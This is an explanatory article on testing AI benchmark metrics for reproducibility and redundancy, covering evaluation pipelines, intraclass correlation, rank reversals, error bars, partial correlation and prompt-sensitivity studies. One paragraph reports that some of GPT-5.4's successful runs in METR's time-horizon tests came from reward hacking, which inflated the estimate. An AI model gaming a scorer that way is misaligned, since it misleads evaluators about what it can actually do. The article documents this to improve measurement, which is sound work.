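# Reproducibility and Redundancy Screening of AI Evaluation Metrics

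## What it means to screen an evaluation metric

In artificial intelligence, an evaluation metric is a rule for turning what a model does into a number, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. Most metrics come as part of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for scoring the answers. Researchers run many models through the same benchmark to compare them. Some benchmarks test knowledge, while others are supposed to measure qualities that are much harder to define, such as honesty or resistance to manipulation.

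Screening a candidate metric means testing the metric itself before anyone accepts it for use. It checks whether the metric gives the same result when another laboratory runs it, or when the same laboratory changes the software or rewords the prompt. It also checks whether the metric adds anything to a simpler quantity that was already available, such as the length of the answers.

### From one question to a score

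Take a multiple-choice question: which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon or (D) carbon dioxide? A model that knows the answer ought to get a point. Whether it does depends on a good deal besides what it knows. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, wrote this dependence down as a formula:

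S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here m is the model and S(m) is its score. The formula reads from the inside out, and each letter stands for a stage that processes the previous stage's output.

D is the dataset. Somebody chose the question, wrote the four options and recorded B as the correct answer. If they had recorded A by mistake, every model that answered B would lose a point.

P is the prompt specification, the text that wraps the question before the model receives it. Even this varies in practice, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, showed by comparing how four popular software libraries present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. The system message in the table is a standing instruction that comes before the question. Temperature, which strictly belongs to the next stage, sets how randomly the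 model chooses each next word.

| Library | What the prompt asks for | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Step-by-step thinking, with no set format for the answer | None | 0.0 for models reached over the internet |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
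| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | The final answer as one of the four letters | None | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | A last line with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The four wordings are prompt variants, which are different phrasings of the same task that should not change the correct answer. The correct answer is nitrogen for all four.

I is inference, the stage at which the model writes its reply. Besides the temperature, the evaluator sets a maximum length and sometimes a stop sequence, a string of characters at which the reply ends. If the maximum is too low, a model that reasons at length will be cut off before it reaches its answer.

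Suppose the model has enough room and writes, "The atmosphere is roughly 78% nitrogen, so it must be (B)." E, the extraction and scoring stage, must turn that sentence into a mark. A program that searches for "Answer:" followed by a letter will find nothing, so the evaluator must have decided beforehand how to score invalid replies like this one. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right and 20 wrong, and the other 20 replies are invalid, it scores 60% when the invalid replies count as errors and 75% when they are left out of the total. The scoring rule is the whole procedure that turns a reply into a number, including how it treats invalid replies.

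A is aggregation, which combines the marks for single questions into one figure, usually an average. If a benchmark has several tasks, A also combines their figures.

Berriche and colleagues divide the last four stages into nine settings: the prompt template, chat format, decoding method (temperature and the like), maximum length, stop sequences, and the rules for extracting answers, grading them, counting unreadable ones, and aggregating the results. An evaluator can change any of these without touching the model, and in their audit a single choice sometimes moved a score by more than 80 percentage points. S(m) therefore depends on both the model and the pipeline. Published scores for two models are comparable only if their pipelines match or someone has shown that the differences between the pipelines are harmless.

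The harness is the software that carries out these stages. It presents tasks to the model, collects its outputs and scores them. Multiple-choice questions need little else, but many current evaluations test agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps. An agent also needs tools, some form of memory and a way to manage its context. The part of the harness that provides these is called the scaffold. Not everyone uses the terms this way. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines "harness" as the structure around the model that lets it carry out a task, including tools, memory and retries, which is mostly what others call the scaffold. The same post explains that this structure matters because a model may finish a long task when the software preserves its progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler setup.

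### Reliability and validity

In measurement science, repeatability is the agreement between repeated measurements made under the same conditions. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the repeat measurements made within a short time. For a benchmark, this means one laboratory running the same model through the same harness twice. The two scores can still differ if the model runs at a nonzero temperature, and some variation remains even at zero because of things like how a provider's servers batch requests.

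Reproducibility is agreement under changed conditions. JCGM defines *measurement reproducibility* as precision under reproducibility conditions, which it describes as different locations, operators and measuring systems. In a note on these conditions, JCGM adds that a specification should give the conditions changed and unchanged, as far as is practical. Without knowing what changed, a claim that a metric "is reproducible" means little, since a score might stay the same in a new laboratory but drop sharply under a new prompt.

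The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the European Union's guidance for developers of general-purpose AI, uses "reproducibility" to mean consistent results from the same data, code and evaluation conditions, which a metrologist would consider much closer to repeatability. The Code lists re-running an evaluation in different conditions under "internal validity", and only as one example of how a developer might demonstrate it. A developer could therefore meet the Code's definition of reproducibility with a score that changes when someone else runs the evaluation in a different harness.

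Both properties belong to reliability, the consistency of a measurement. Reliability is separate from validity, which is whether a metric measures what it is named for. For example, a laboratory could store a model's answers to medical questions, count the Latin words in them and publish the total as "medical knowledge". Anyone who repeated the count on the same files would get the same total, but it would measure the model's use of Latin words, not its medical knowledge. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about fairness indicators, which can give the same result at every calculation and still rest on a distorted proxy for the injustice in question.

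METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then read the successful runs and found that some came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting the task or the scorer without doing the intended work. With those runs removed, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Rerunning the same tasks with the same scorer would not have exposed the problem, because the scorer would still have counted the shortcuts as successes.

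Berriche and colleagues state that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for valid evaluation. A score that depends as much on the harness as on the model can hardly be a measurement of the model. A screen can therefore give good grounds for rejecting a metric, but because reliability is not sufficient, a metric that passes may still be a bad one.

### The two questions of a screen

To test whether a result survives a change of conditions, an evaluator has to decide which changes count, because some differences between harnesses are supposed to affect the result. If the aim is to find the most a model can do and a better scaffold raises the score, the earlier figure was too low, and the change is not a flaw in the metric. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union,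 sensibly recommends that evaluators always grade outputs in the same way, but let the purpose determine how strictly they standardise the prompts and settings that generate those outputs. A fair test of reproducibility therefore varies the conditions that are meant to be irrelevant to the claim. For example, the exact wording of a question is irrelevant to the claim that model X is more honest than model Y, but the choice of tools is relevant to the claim that model X cannot carry out a particular cyberattack.

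The second question is how redundant a metric is, meaning how much of its information a simpler or existing measure already contains. A simple quantity that may account for the metric's results is called a proxy. Common candidates are response length, accuracy on ordinary questions and task difficulty. Automated grading makes this problem more likely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the decision to automate favours whatever a machine can easily score, and that evaluators can end up measuring a proxy instead of what they meant to measure.

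Incremental validity is a stricter standard than non-redundancy. It is how much a metric improves the prediction of some outcome when simpler measures are already in use. Redundancy can be measured with only the metric and the proxy, but incremental validity also requires data on the outcome, such as how often a model misleads its users after release. Such data are hard to obtain.

An invented honesty score shows how the two tests come apart. In its first version, the score is the percentage of questions with a false premise ("Why did Napoleon invade Australia?") on which the model points out the error. In the second version the evaluator asks a factual question neutrally, asks it again while pressing the model towards a false answer, and records how often the model keeps to what it first said. Here are made-up results for four models, next to their accuracy on an ordinary factual quiz, all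 in per cent:

| Model | Quiz accuracy | False premise, harness 1 | False premise, harness 2 | Pressure, wording 1 | Pressure, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 81 | 80 | 62 | 70 |
| X | 80 | 71 | 72 | 84 | 58 |
| Y | 70 | 62 | 61 | 55 | 79 |
| Z | 60 | 52 | 52 | 77 | 61 |

The false-premise version is highly reproducible across the two harnesses. No score moves by more than a point, and the order of the models never changes. But each model's honesty score is its quiz accuracy minus nine, to within a point. This makes sense, since a model has to know that Napoleon never invaded Australia before it can object to a question that assumes he did. The score is therefore redundant, and a developer who used it to call W "the most honest model" would really be reporting that W knew the most facts.

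The pressure version shows the opposite pattern. Quiz accuracy barely predicts its scores, so it passes the redundancy test. But when the evaluator rewords the pressure, X falls from first to last and Y rises from last to first. A change in which of two models scores higher is called a rank reversal, and here every pair of models reverses.

A weak correlation with the proxy may mean that a metric measures something new or that it is very noisy, since a random number would also be unrelated to quiz accuracy. It therefore makes sense to establish stability first. A test of incremental validity would also catch the noise, because random numbers do not help predict anything.

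### Who relies on the scores

Benchmark results have influenced spending as well as research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, on which the advanced AI systems of the day failed to beat simpler statistical methods. The result helped bring on a long slump in funding. Today companies consult scores when they choose a model, so a bad metric costs them money and perhaps leaves them with a worse product.

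The stakes are higher when a developer uses metrics to decide whether a model is safe to release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety in AI agents, treats metrics as parts of release gates, the conditions a system must meet before launch. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that safety claims about frontier models are now used to justify release decisions, regulatory compliance and public assurances, while reproducibility remains optional. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a partly redacted risk report, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations, but third parties still could not reproduce the safety claims.

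In the European Union a score can also decide how much scrutiny a model receives. The Code of Practice is a voluntary tool, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains, meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it must normally bring in independent external evaluators for their riskiest models. They may skip this if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, and under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* one condition is that the new model scores no higher on the relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. (The developer must also foresee no materially different risks and know of no other differences that would materially raise them.)

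Irreproducible and redundant metrics could both do damage here. If a benchmark's results shift by several points between harnesses, a developer may earn or lose the exemption because of a formatting choice. The Code tells developers to leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error, but they can't determine that margin without knowing how much the scores vary. Redundancy is harder to notice because five benchmarks that all track general ability look like separate checks but amount to roughly one. A model could pass them all while being more inclined to deceive than its predecessor. Common practice is not yet much help. When NIST, the US standards agency, released draft guidance on automated benchmarks for comment in early 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning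 to emerge".

### How researchers run the tests

The most direct way to test stability is to reword the prompt and keep everything else the same. Other experiments change the harness or the scoring rule. If researchers have kept the model's raw replies, they can grade them under a second rule without rerunning the model. Comparisons between laboratories, hosting providers and dates use each pipeline as its owner runs it. This is closer to how scores circulate in practice, but it makes the cause of a difference harder to identify. Researchers usually measure stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things measured.

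Researchers test a metric against response length by adjusting the scores for length, or by submitting the same answer to every question and seeing how many points it earns. They test it against accuracy and task difficulty to check whether a metric meant to capture a separate property is measuring general ability instead. These tests often use a partial correlation, which removes the influence of accuracy or difficulty before comparing two measures. Model panel studies correlate many benchmarks across the same set of models to see which benchmarks rank the models similarly.

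Other fields have screened their measures for longer. Radiologists scan the same patient twice and compare the measurements, and organisers of interlaboratory trials send identical samples to many laboratories. Software engineers have checked whether elaborate measures of code complexity add anything to a line count, and psychologists ask whether a new test predicts anything that existing ones do not.

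## How stability and redundancy are calculated

A stability test produces a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each harness, prompt variant or laboratory. The columns nearly always differ a little, and the evaluator has to work out how much of the variation comes from the models and how much from the test conditions. A redundancy test starts from a similar table, but each column is a different metric.

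### Splitting a score into its sources

The usual tool for stability is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests. It treats a score as a sum of effects. Suppose an evaluator runs every model in every harness with every prompt variant. The score of model m in harness h with prompt p is then

X = μ + m + h + p + mh + mp + hp + e

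Here μ is the average of the whole table, and m is how far the model is above or below it. The harness effect h and the prompt effect p are the same for every model. For example, a harness that accepts sloppily formatted answers raises all the scores. The pairs of letters are interactions. If one model writes its answers in exactly the format that harness 2 is designed for, it gains more from harness 2 than other models do, and the extra gain is part of mh. The term e is whatever remains, including random variation between runs.

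If the effects are independent of each other, their variances add up:

σ²(X) = σ²(m) + σ²(h) + σ²(p) + σ²(mh) + σ²(mp) + σ²(hp) + σ²(e)

Only σ²(m) describes differences between the models. The other terms may or may not count as error, depending on what the score is for. If the evaluator only wants to rank the models, a harness that adds seven points to everyone does no harm, so the error consists of the terms that affect some models more than others. If the level of the score matters, everything except σ²(m) is error. For an average over H harnesses and P prompts:

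relative error = σ²(mh)/H + σ²(mp)/P + σ²(e)/(H × P)

absolute error = relative error + σ²(h)/H + σ²(p)/P + σ²(hp)/(H × P)

Reliability is σ²(m) divided by the sum of σ²(m) and whichever error applies. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the theory, divides the work into two phases. A generalizability study estimates the variances from existing data. A decision study then puts different values of H and P into the formulas to predict the reliability of other designs.

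The answer can save a lot of money. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, split up the variance in a safety benchmark on which other language models acted as judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt, taken alone, for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Going up to five prompts and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%. (Anyone comparing such figures should check what each term contains, because Messing counts different agent harnesses as prompt variants.)

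Adding questions can't make up for having a single judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out why from 350,000 scores that language-model judges gave to other systems. The error from the interaction between system and judge shrinks only when the evaluator adds judges. With one judge, reliability therefore can't rise above σ²(m)/(σ²(m) + σ²(mj)), however many questions are used, where σ²(mj) is the variance of that interaction. For questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversation, this ceiling was 0.60 when estimated from a panel of nine judges and 0.80 from the six current-generation ones, so it depends heavily on which judges the evaluator considers eligible. It also depends on the scoring method. When the judges compared two answers instead of grading each on a scale, the ceiling rose to 0.986, though the system presented first then won 8.6 percentage points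 more often. The same algebra applies to harnesses, so adding questions within one harness does not reduce the interaction between system and harness, σ²(mh).

### Two kinds of agreement

With a single changed condition the calculation fits on a page. Here are four models in two harnesses, with invented scores:

| Model | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| B | 65 | 68 | 66.5 |
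| C | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| D | 75 | 82 | 78.5 |
| Mean | 67.5 | 75 | 71.25 |

The calculation starts with three mean squares. The mean square for models is the sum of the four squared differences between each model's mean score and the overall mean of 71.25, multiplied by the number of harnesses (2) and divided by the number of models minus one (3). This gives 85.5. The mean square for harnesses is calculated the same way from the harness means, with the roles of models and harnesses swapped, and is 112.5. The residual mean square is calculated from what is left of each score after subtracting the model and harness effects, and is 5.5.

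These are not yet the variances, because the row and column means contain some residual noise too. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the formulas that remove it:

σ²(m) = (85.5 − 5.5) / 2 = 40

σ²(h) = (112.5 − 5.5) / 4 = 26.75

σ²(e) = 5.5

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, comes in two forms that correspond to the two kinds of error:

absolute-agreement ICC = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(h) + σ²(e)) = 40 / 72.25 = 0.55

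consistency ICC = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(e)) = 40 / 45.5 = 0.88

Reporting only the consistency figure (0.88) would make the metric look solid, while reporting only absolute agreement (0.55) would make it look nearly useless. The figures differ because harness 2 gives the models 7.5 points more on average. Absolute agreement is the right figure for a fixed pass mark. If a developer may release any model that scores at least 66, two models pass in harness 1 and all four pass in harness 2. Consistency is the right figure for a ranking, since a bonus that every model receives cannot change the order. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for people who rate photographs. Consistency is enough for picking out the highest-rated faces, but selecting every face above a set score requires absolute agreement.

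Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when the conditions differ systematically. They also warn against an older one-way ICC, which assumes no such difference. It would give 0.45 here, which estimates neither quantity.

In a decision study on these numbers, averaging each model's scores over three harnesses would raise absolute agreement, which the pass mark depends on, to 0.79, and averaging over four would raise it to 0.83. However, σ²(h) was estimated from only two harnesses, and adding a third could easily double or halve the estimate.

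Because e includes the interaction here, the residual of 5.5 may mean that different models really do score better in different harnesses, or just that the models answered a little differently the second time. Only repeated runs in the same harness can separate the two explanations, and each repeat must generate a new response. When Anand ran each judgment three times, 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as identical copies, because the software that relayed the requests had stored the earlier responses. Counting those copies as repeats would have made the judges look almost perfectly repeatable.

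The ICC also depends on which models are in the table. If the evaluator drops A and B and repeats the calculation with C and D, σ²(m) falls from 40 to 5. Absolute agreement falls to 0.12 and consistency to 0.69, even though the benchmark and the harnesses are the same. Anand found this effect in real data. Among ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up only 1.9 to 4.2% of the variance on three of four sets of questions. A buyer can therefore learn little about two leading models with similar scores from a high ICC calculated on a mix of weak and strong models.

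The smallest difference between two models that a test can reliably detect, in the units of the score, is about 1.96 × √(2 × relative error). With a relative error of 5.5, this comes to 6.5 points, which is more than the 5 points between each model and the next in harness 1.

### Counting reversals

Model B beats model A in harness 1 and loses to it in harness 2. Kendall's tau measures this kind of disagreement directly. It takes every possible pair of models and compares the number that keep their order with the number that reverse:

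τ = (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / all pairs

Four models make six pairs. Five keep their order and one reverses, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. τ ranges from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to 1, when the rankings are identical. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tests models under many configurations and averages τ over every pair of configurations. It also reports a rank-reversal rate, the share of configurations in which two models rank in the less common order.

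Tau does not measure how far apart the models' scores are. A reversal between two models a tenth of a point apart counts as much as one between the best and the worst, which is why the consistency ICC can be 0.88 while one pair in six changes places. Tau is also crude for small panels. With four models it can take only seven values, and two random rankings would have a tau of 0.67 or higher one time in six. The tau in this example is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is stable, and no tau could be strong evidence with so few models.

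### Error from the questions themselves

Every calculation so far has treated the questions as given. But a benchmark of 200 questions is a sample of the questions that its makers could have written, and another 200 would have produced other scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from an infinite pool. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n questions is

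SE = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

A model that scores 70% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of 3.3 points. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from about 64% to 76%.

This formula assumes that the questions are independent. In reading tests, several questions often refer to one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get them all wrong. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for the correlation between scores within a group. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the simple one.

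Comparisons between models can be more precise, because both models can take the same questions. If two models find the same questions hard, part of their sampling error cancels out:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))

where r is the correlation between their scores question by question. If both standard errors are 3.3 and r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference drops from 4.6 to 3.3 points, at no cost.

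In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separated the noise caused by the choice of questions from the noise caused by a model giving different answers to the same question. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, answer noise was usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. An evaluator can reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired test, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove answer noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and, in one of Miller's examples, triples the part of the variance that averaging cannot remove.

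The usual interval is too narrow for small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests in which they knew each model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious when measured accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 questions out of 20 right, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%.

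Answer noise can also explain the ambiguous residual in the worked example. Suppose the benchmark has 200 questions and the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across them, as in one of Miller's illustrations. Two runs in the same harness would then differ by chance, with an error variance of about 8 squared points. The residual was 5.5, so the results in the table could arise even if the harnesses did not favour different models.

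An error bar that accounts only for the choice of questions leaves out variance from the harness, the prompt and the judge. This matters more as benchmarks grow, because the error bar shrinks while the omitted variance stays the same. In two applications, Messing found that conventional standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that included the rest of the pipeline.

### Removing the influence of a proxy

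Redundancy needs a different set of calculations. Take a candidate honesty metric (M), a proxy such as accuracy on a factual quiz (P), and an outcome that the metric is supposed to predict (O), such as how seldom a model misleads its users. Across a panel of models the metric correlates with the outcome at 0.50, which looks respectable. But the proxy correlates with the outcome at 0.60 and with the metric at 0.80. The partial correlation is the correlation between metric and outcome after removing what the proxy predicts of each:

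r(MO·P) = (r(MO) − r(MP) × r(PO)) / √((1 − r(MP)²) × (1 − r(PO)²))

= (0.50 − 0.80 × 0.60) / √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.02 / 0.48 = 0.04

If the metric were related to the outcome only through quiz accuracy, their correlation would be 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The observed correlation is 0.50, so the metric has almost no relationship with the outcome beyond what quiz accuracy accounts for.

The same numbers give the incremental R-squared, which measures incremental validity. R-squared is the share of the outcome's variance that a prediction accounts for. The evaluator predicts the outcome from the proxy alone, then from the proxy and the metric together, and subtracts. The proxy alone gives 0.60² = 0.360. With both, R-squared is

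(r(MO)² + r(PO)² − 2 × r(MO) × r(PO) × r(MP)) / (1 − r(MP)²) = (0.25 + 0.36 − 0.48) / 0.36 = 0.361

So a metric that explains 25% of the variance on its own adds about 0.1% to what quiz accuracy already explains.

Adding any column to the prediction, even one of random digits, will raise R-squared a little in the data used to fit it. With 18 models and a proxy that already explains 36% of the variance, random digits add 4 percentage points on average. A gain of that size is therefore no evidence that a metric adds information, and the evaluator should check the prediction on models that were not used to fit it.

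A small partial correlation needs the same caution. With 18 models, a result of 0.04 has a 95% interval from about −0.45 to 0.51, which is too wide to establish redundancy. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-safety benchmarks with success on ordinary tasks. It used ranks instead of raw scores, to limit the influence of extreme values, and removed what a composite of two knowledge tests predicted. The partial correlations for all three safety scores were between −0.23 and 0.23. Because the panel could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, the paper did not conclude that the scores were unrelated to task success.

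Partial correlation also requires someone to name the proxy in advance. Principal component analysis measures overlap among many metrics without singling one out. It rescales each metric to a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of metrics that varies most across the models, called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance that a component captures is its eigenvalue. If five metrics are uncorrelated, all five eigenvalues are 1. If they all correlate with each other at 0.80, one eigenvalue is 4.2 and the other four are 0.2, so the first component captures 84% of the variance in all five metrics.

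In small panels, chance correlations can produce large eigenvalues. Two columns of random numbers for 18 models will correlate at about 0.2 on average, positively or negatively, and their first eigenvalue will be about 1.2 instead of 1. Horn's parallel analysis corrects for this. The researcher generates many sets of random data with the same number of models and metrics as the real table, runs the component analysis on each, and keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds what the random sets typically produce (often their average or 95th percentile). Wang and colleagues applied it to five variables across 18 models, and no component met the threshold. They took this as a sign that the panel was too small to reveal a shared structure, not as proof that the benchmarks measure five separate things.

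### Why stability comes first

All of these redundancy tests rest on correlations, and noise weakens correlations. If two metrics have reliabilities rel(1) and rel(2), and their errors are independent, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(rel(1) × rel(2)). Reversing this is called the correction for attenuation:

corrected r = observed r / √(rel(1) × rel(2))

Suppose a new metric has a reliability of 0.6, an established one has 0.8, and they correlate at 0.60. The two seem to share only 36% of their variance. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.60/√(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.87, which corresponds to 75% shared variance, so most of the apparent difference between the metrics was noise. Even if they measured exactly the same thing, their observed correlation could not be much above 0.69.

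Noise in the proxy can also make a redundant metric appear to add predictive value, an error that is easier to miss. Suppose the new metric and the quiz both measure only general ability, with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and true ability correlates with the outcome at 0.7. The new metric is then completely redundant, but its partial correlation with the outcome, controlling for quiz accuracy, is 0.19. Because the quiz measures ability imperfectly, controlling for it leaves some variation in ability, which still correlates with the new metric. An evaluator with a large enough panel would find this result statistically significant and credit the metric with incremental validity it does not have. The proxy therefore needs a reliability check as much as the candidate does.

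The correction for attenuation can also mislead. It assumes independent errors, but two metrics often share a harness or a judge. If a harness cuts off one model's long answers, that model loses points on both metrics, and the observed correlation already includes the shared error. The correction then inflates it further. Underestimating the reliabilities also inflates the corrected correlation. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 in place of 0.6 and 0.8, it would be 1.10, which is impossible.

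The correction also requires the right kind of reliability. If every model took the test in the same harness, a bonus common to all of them doesn't affect the correlation, so the evaluator should use the consistency ICC. For the four models above, and a second metric without any error, an observed correlation of 0.60 corrects to 0.64 with the consistency ICC and to 0.81 with the absolute ICC. The correction can't compensate for a small panel, because it magnifies the uncertainty along with the estimate. With 18 models, the 95% interval around an observed 0.60 runs from 0.19 to 0.83. Dividing by √0.48 widens it to 0.27 to 1.20, which leaves the evaluator knowing almost nothing about redundancy. It makes more sense to reduce the metric's error first, by averaging over more runs or prompts, than to correct the correlation afterwards.

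In *Combining Multiple Magnetic Resonance Imaging Sequences Provides Independent Reproducible Radiomics Features*, Lecler, Duron and colleagues (2019) followed this order with measurements that software had extracted from medical scans. They started with 510 measurements per patient and discarded those that changed when someone redrew the outline of the gland. They then grouped the remaining 145 by their correlations into 51 clusters. If they had clustered first, unstable measurements would have tended to form their own clusters and be mistaken for independent information.

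### Screening many candidates at once

Lecler and colleagues studied 37 patients and warn that taking so many measurements on so few people risks overfitting, or finding patterns that fit the data at hand but don't hold in new data. Evaluators who test many metrics on a few models face the same risk. Suppose a team screens 20 worthless metrics and passes any whose partial correlation with an outcome is significant at the 5% level. On average, one will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

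A user cares more about how many of the accepted metrics are worthless. Suppose a team screens 100 candidates, of which 10 add something, and the panel is large enough to detect half of those 10. Five good metrics pass, along with 5% of the other 90, which is four or five. Nearly half of the accepted metrics are false passes, even though the team used the conventional threshold throughout.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 candidates, a metric would need a p-value below 0.0005, and few panels of models are large enough for a good metric to achieve that. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times the share of false passes the team will tolerate. It then finds the last p-value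 that is no greater than its threshold and accepts every metric up to that point. Either method works only if the team counts everything it tried, including abandoned versions.

Neither correction helps when a screen passes a metric because its correlation with a proxy is not significant. Such a screen wrongly passes a redundant metric when there are too few models to detect the overlap, and a stricter significance threshold makes this more likely. The evaluator should instead set a maximum tolerable correlation beforehand and require the whole confidence interval to lie below it.

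Small panels can also produce spurious correlations. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between a safety benchmark for recognising harmless behaviour and one for refusing harmful tasks, and interpreted it as a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 0.02 was itself unstable because the 18 models came from only eight organisations, and models from the same developer tend to resemble each other. Leaving out a single organisation could change the correlation to values between −0.22 and 0.39.

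## Experiments that vary the prompt

Some of the largest recorded swings in scores come from prompt changes that most readers would overlook. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering style of prompts without changing the wording. They wrote a grammar to generate these variants, which is a set of rules for building a prompt from fields. Each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Their program, FormatSpread, measures a model's accuracy on formats drawn at random from the grammar and reports the spread, the best accuracy minus the worst.

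The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten formats for each task. The spread reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B and, in a wider search over 320 formats, 88 points for LLaMA-2-70B. In one task, which asks what type of stereotype a passage contains, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. GPT-3.5, the only commercial model in the study, had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats.

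Changing the prompt format also changed how models ranked. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would put the other model ahead by at least two points. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so the choice of questions can't easily explain them. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving every model the same format does not make a comparison fair.

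### From formatting to wording

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of the instructions. They had GPT-3.5 produce more than 200 paraphrases per task for 25 tasks, partly by rewording the original instruction and partly by describing the task and then writing new instructions from the description. Human annotators discarded the bad paraphrases, about 10% on LMENTRY, a set of simple word puzzles, and 16% on the harder BIG-bench Hard. This left roughly 240 and 175 instructions per task, respectively, and the researchers tested each on 100 questions. Including 14 further tasks with human-written paraphrases and a small test of OpenAI models, the study covered 39 tasks and 20 models.

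When a single word was changed from "excludes" to "lacks" in a request for a word without a certain letter, Flan-T5-large's score fell by 28 points on average, while the larger Flan-T5-XL's rose by 46.

Mizrahi and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if every instruction ranks the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With hundreds of instructions, W is almost the same as the average rank correlation between two of them. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. The paper also found that 15 of the 25 tasks had at least one pair of instructions whose rankings mostly disagreed. The W values are better evidence of how much rankings depend on the instruction, because 175 instructions form more than 15,000 pairs, and the worst of these will look bad even on a fairly stable benchmark.

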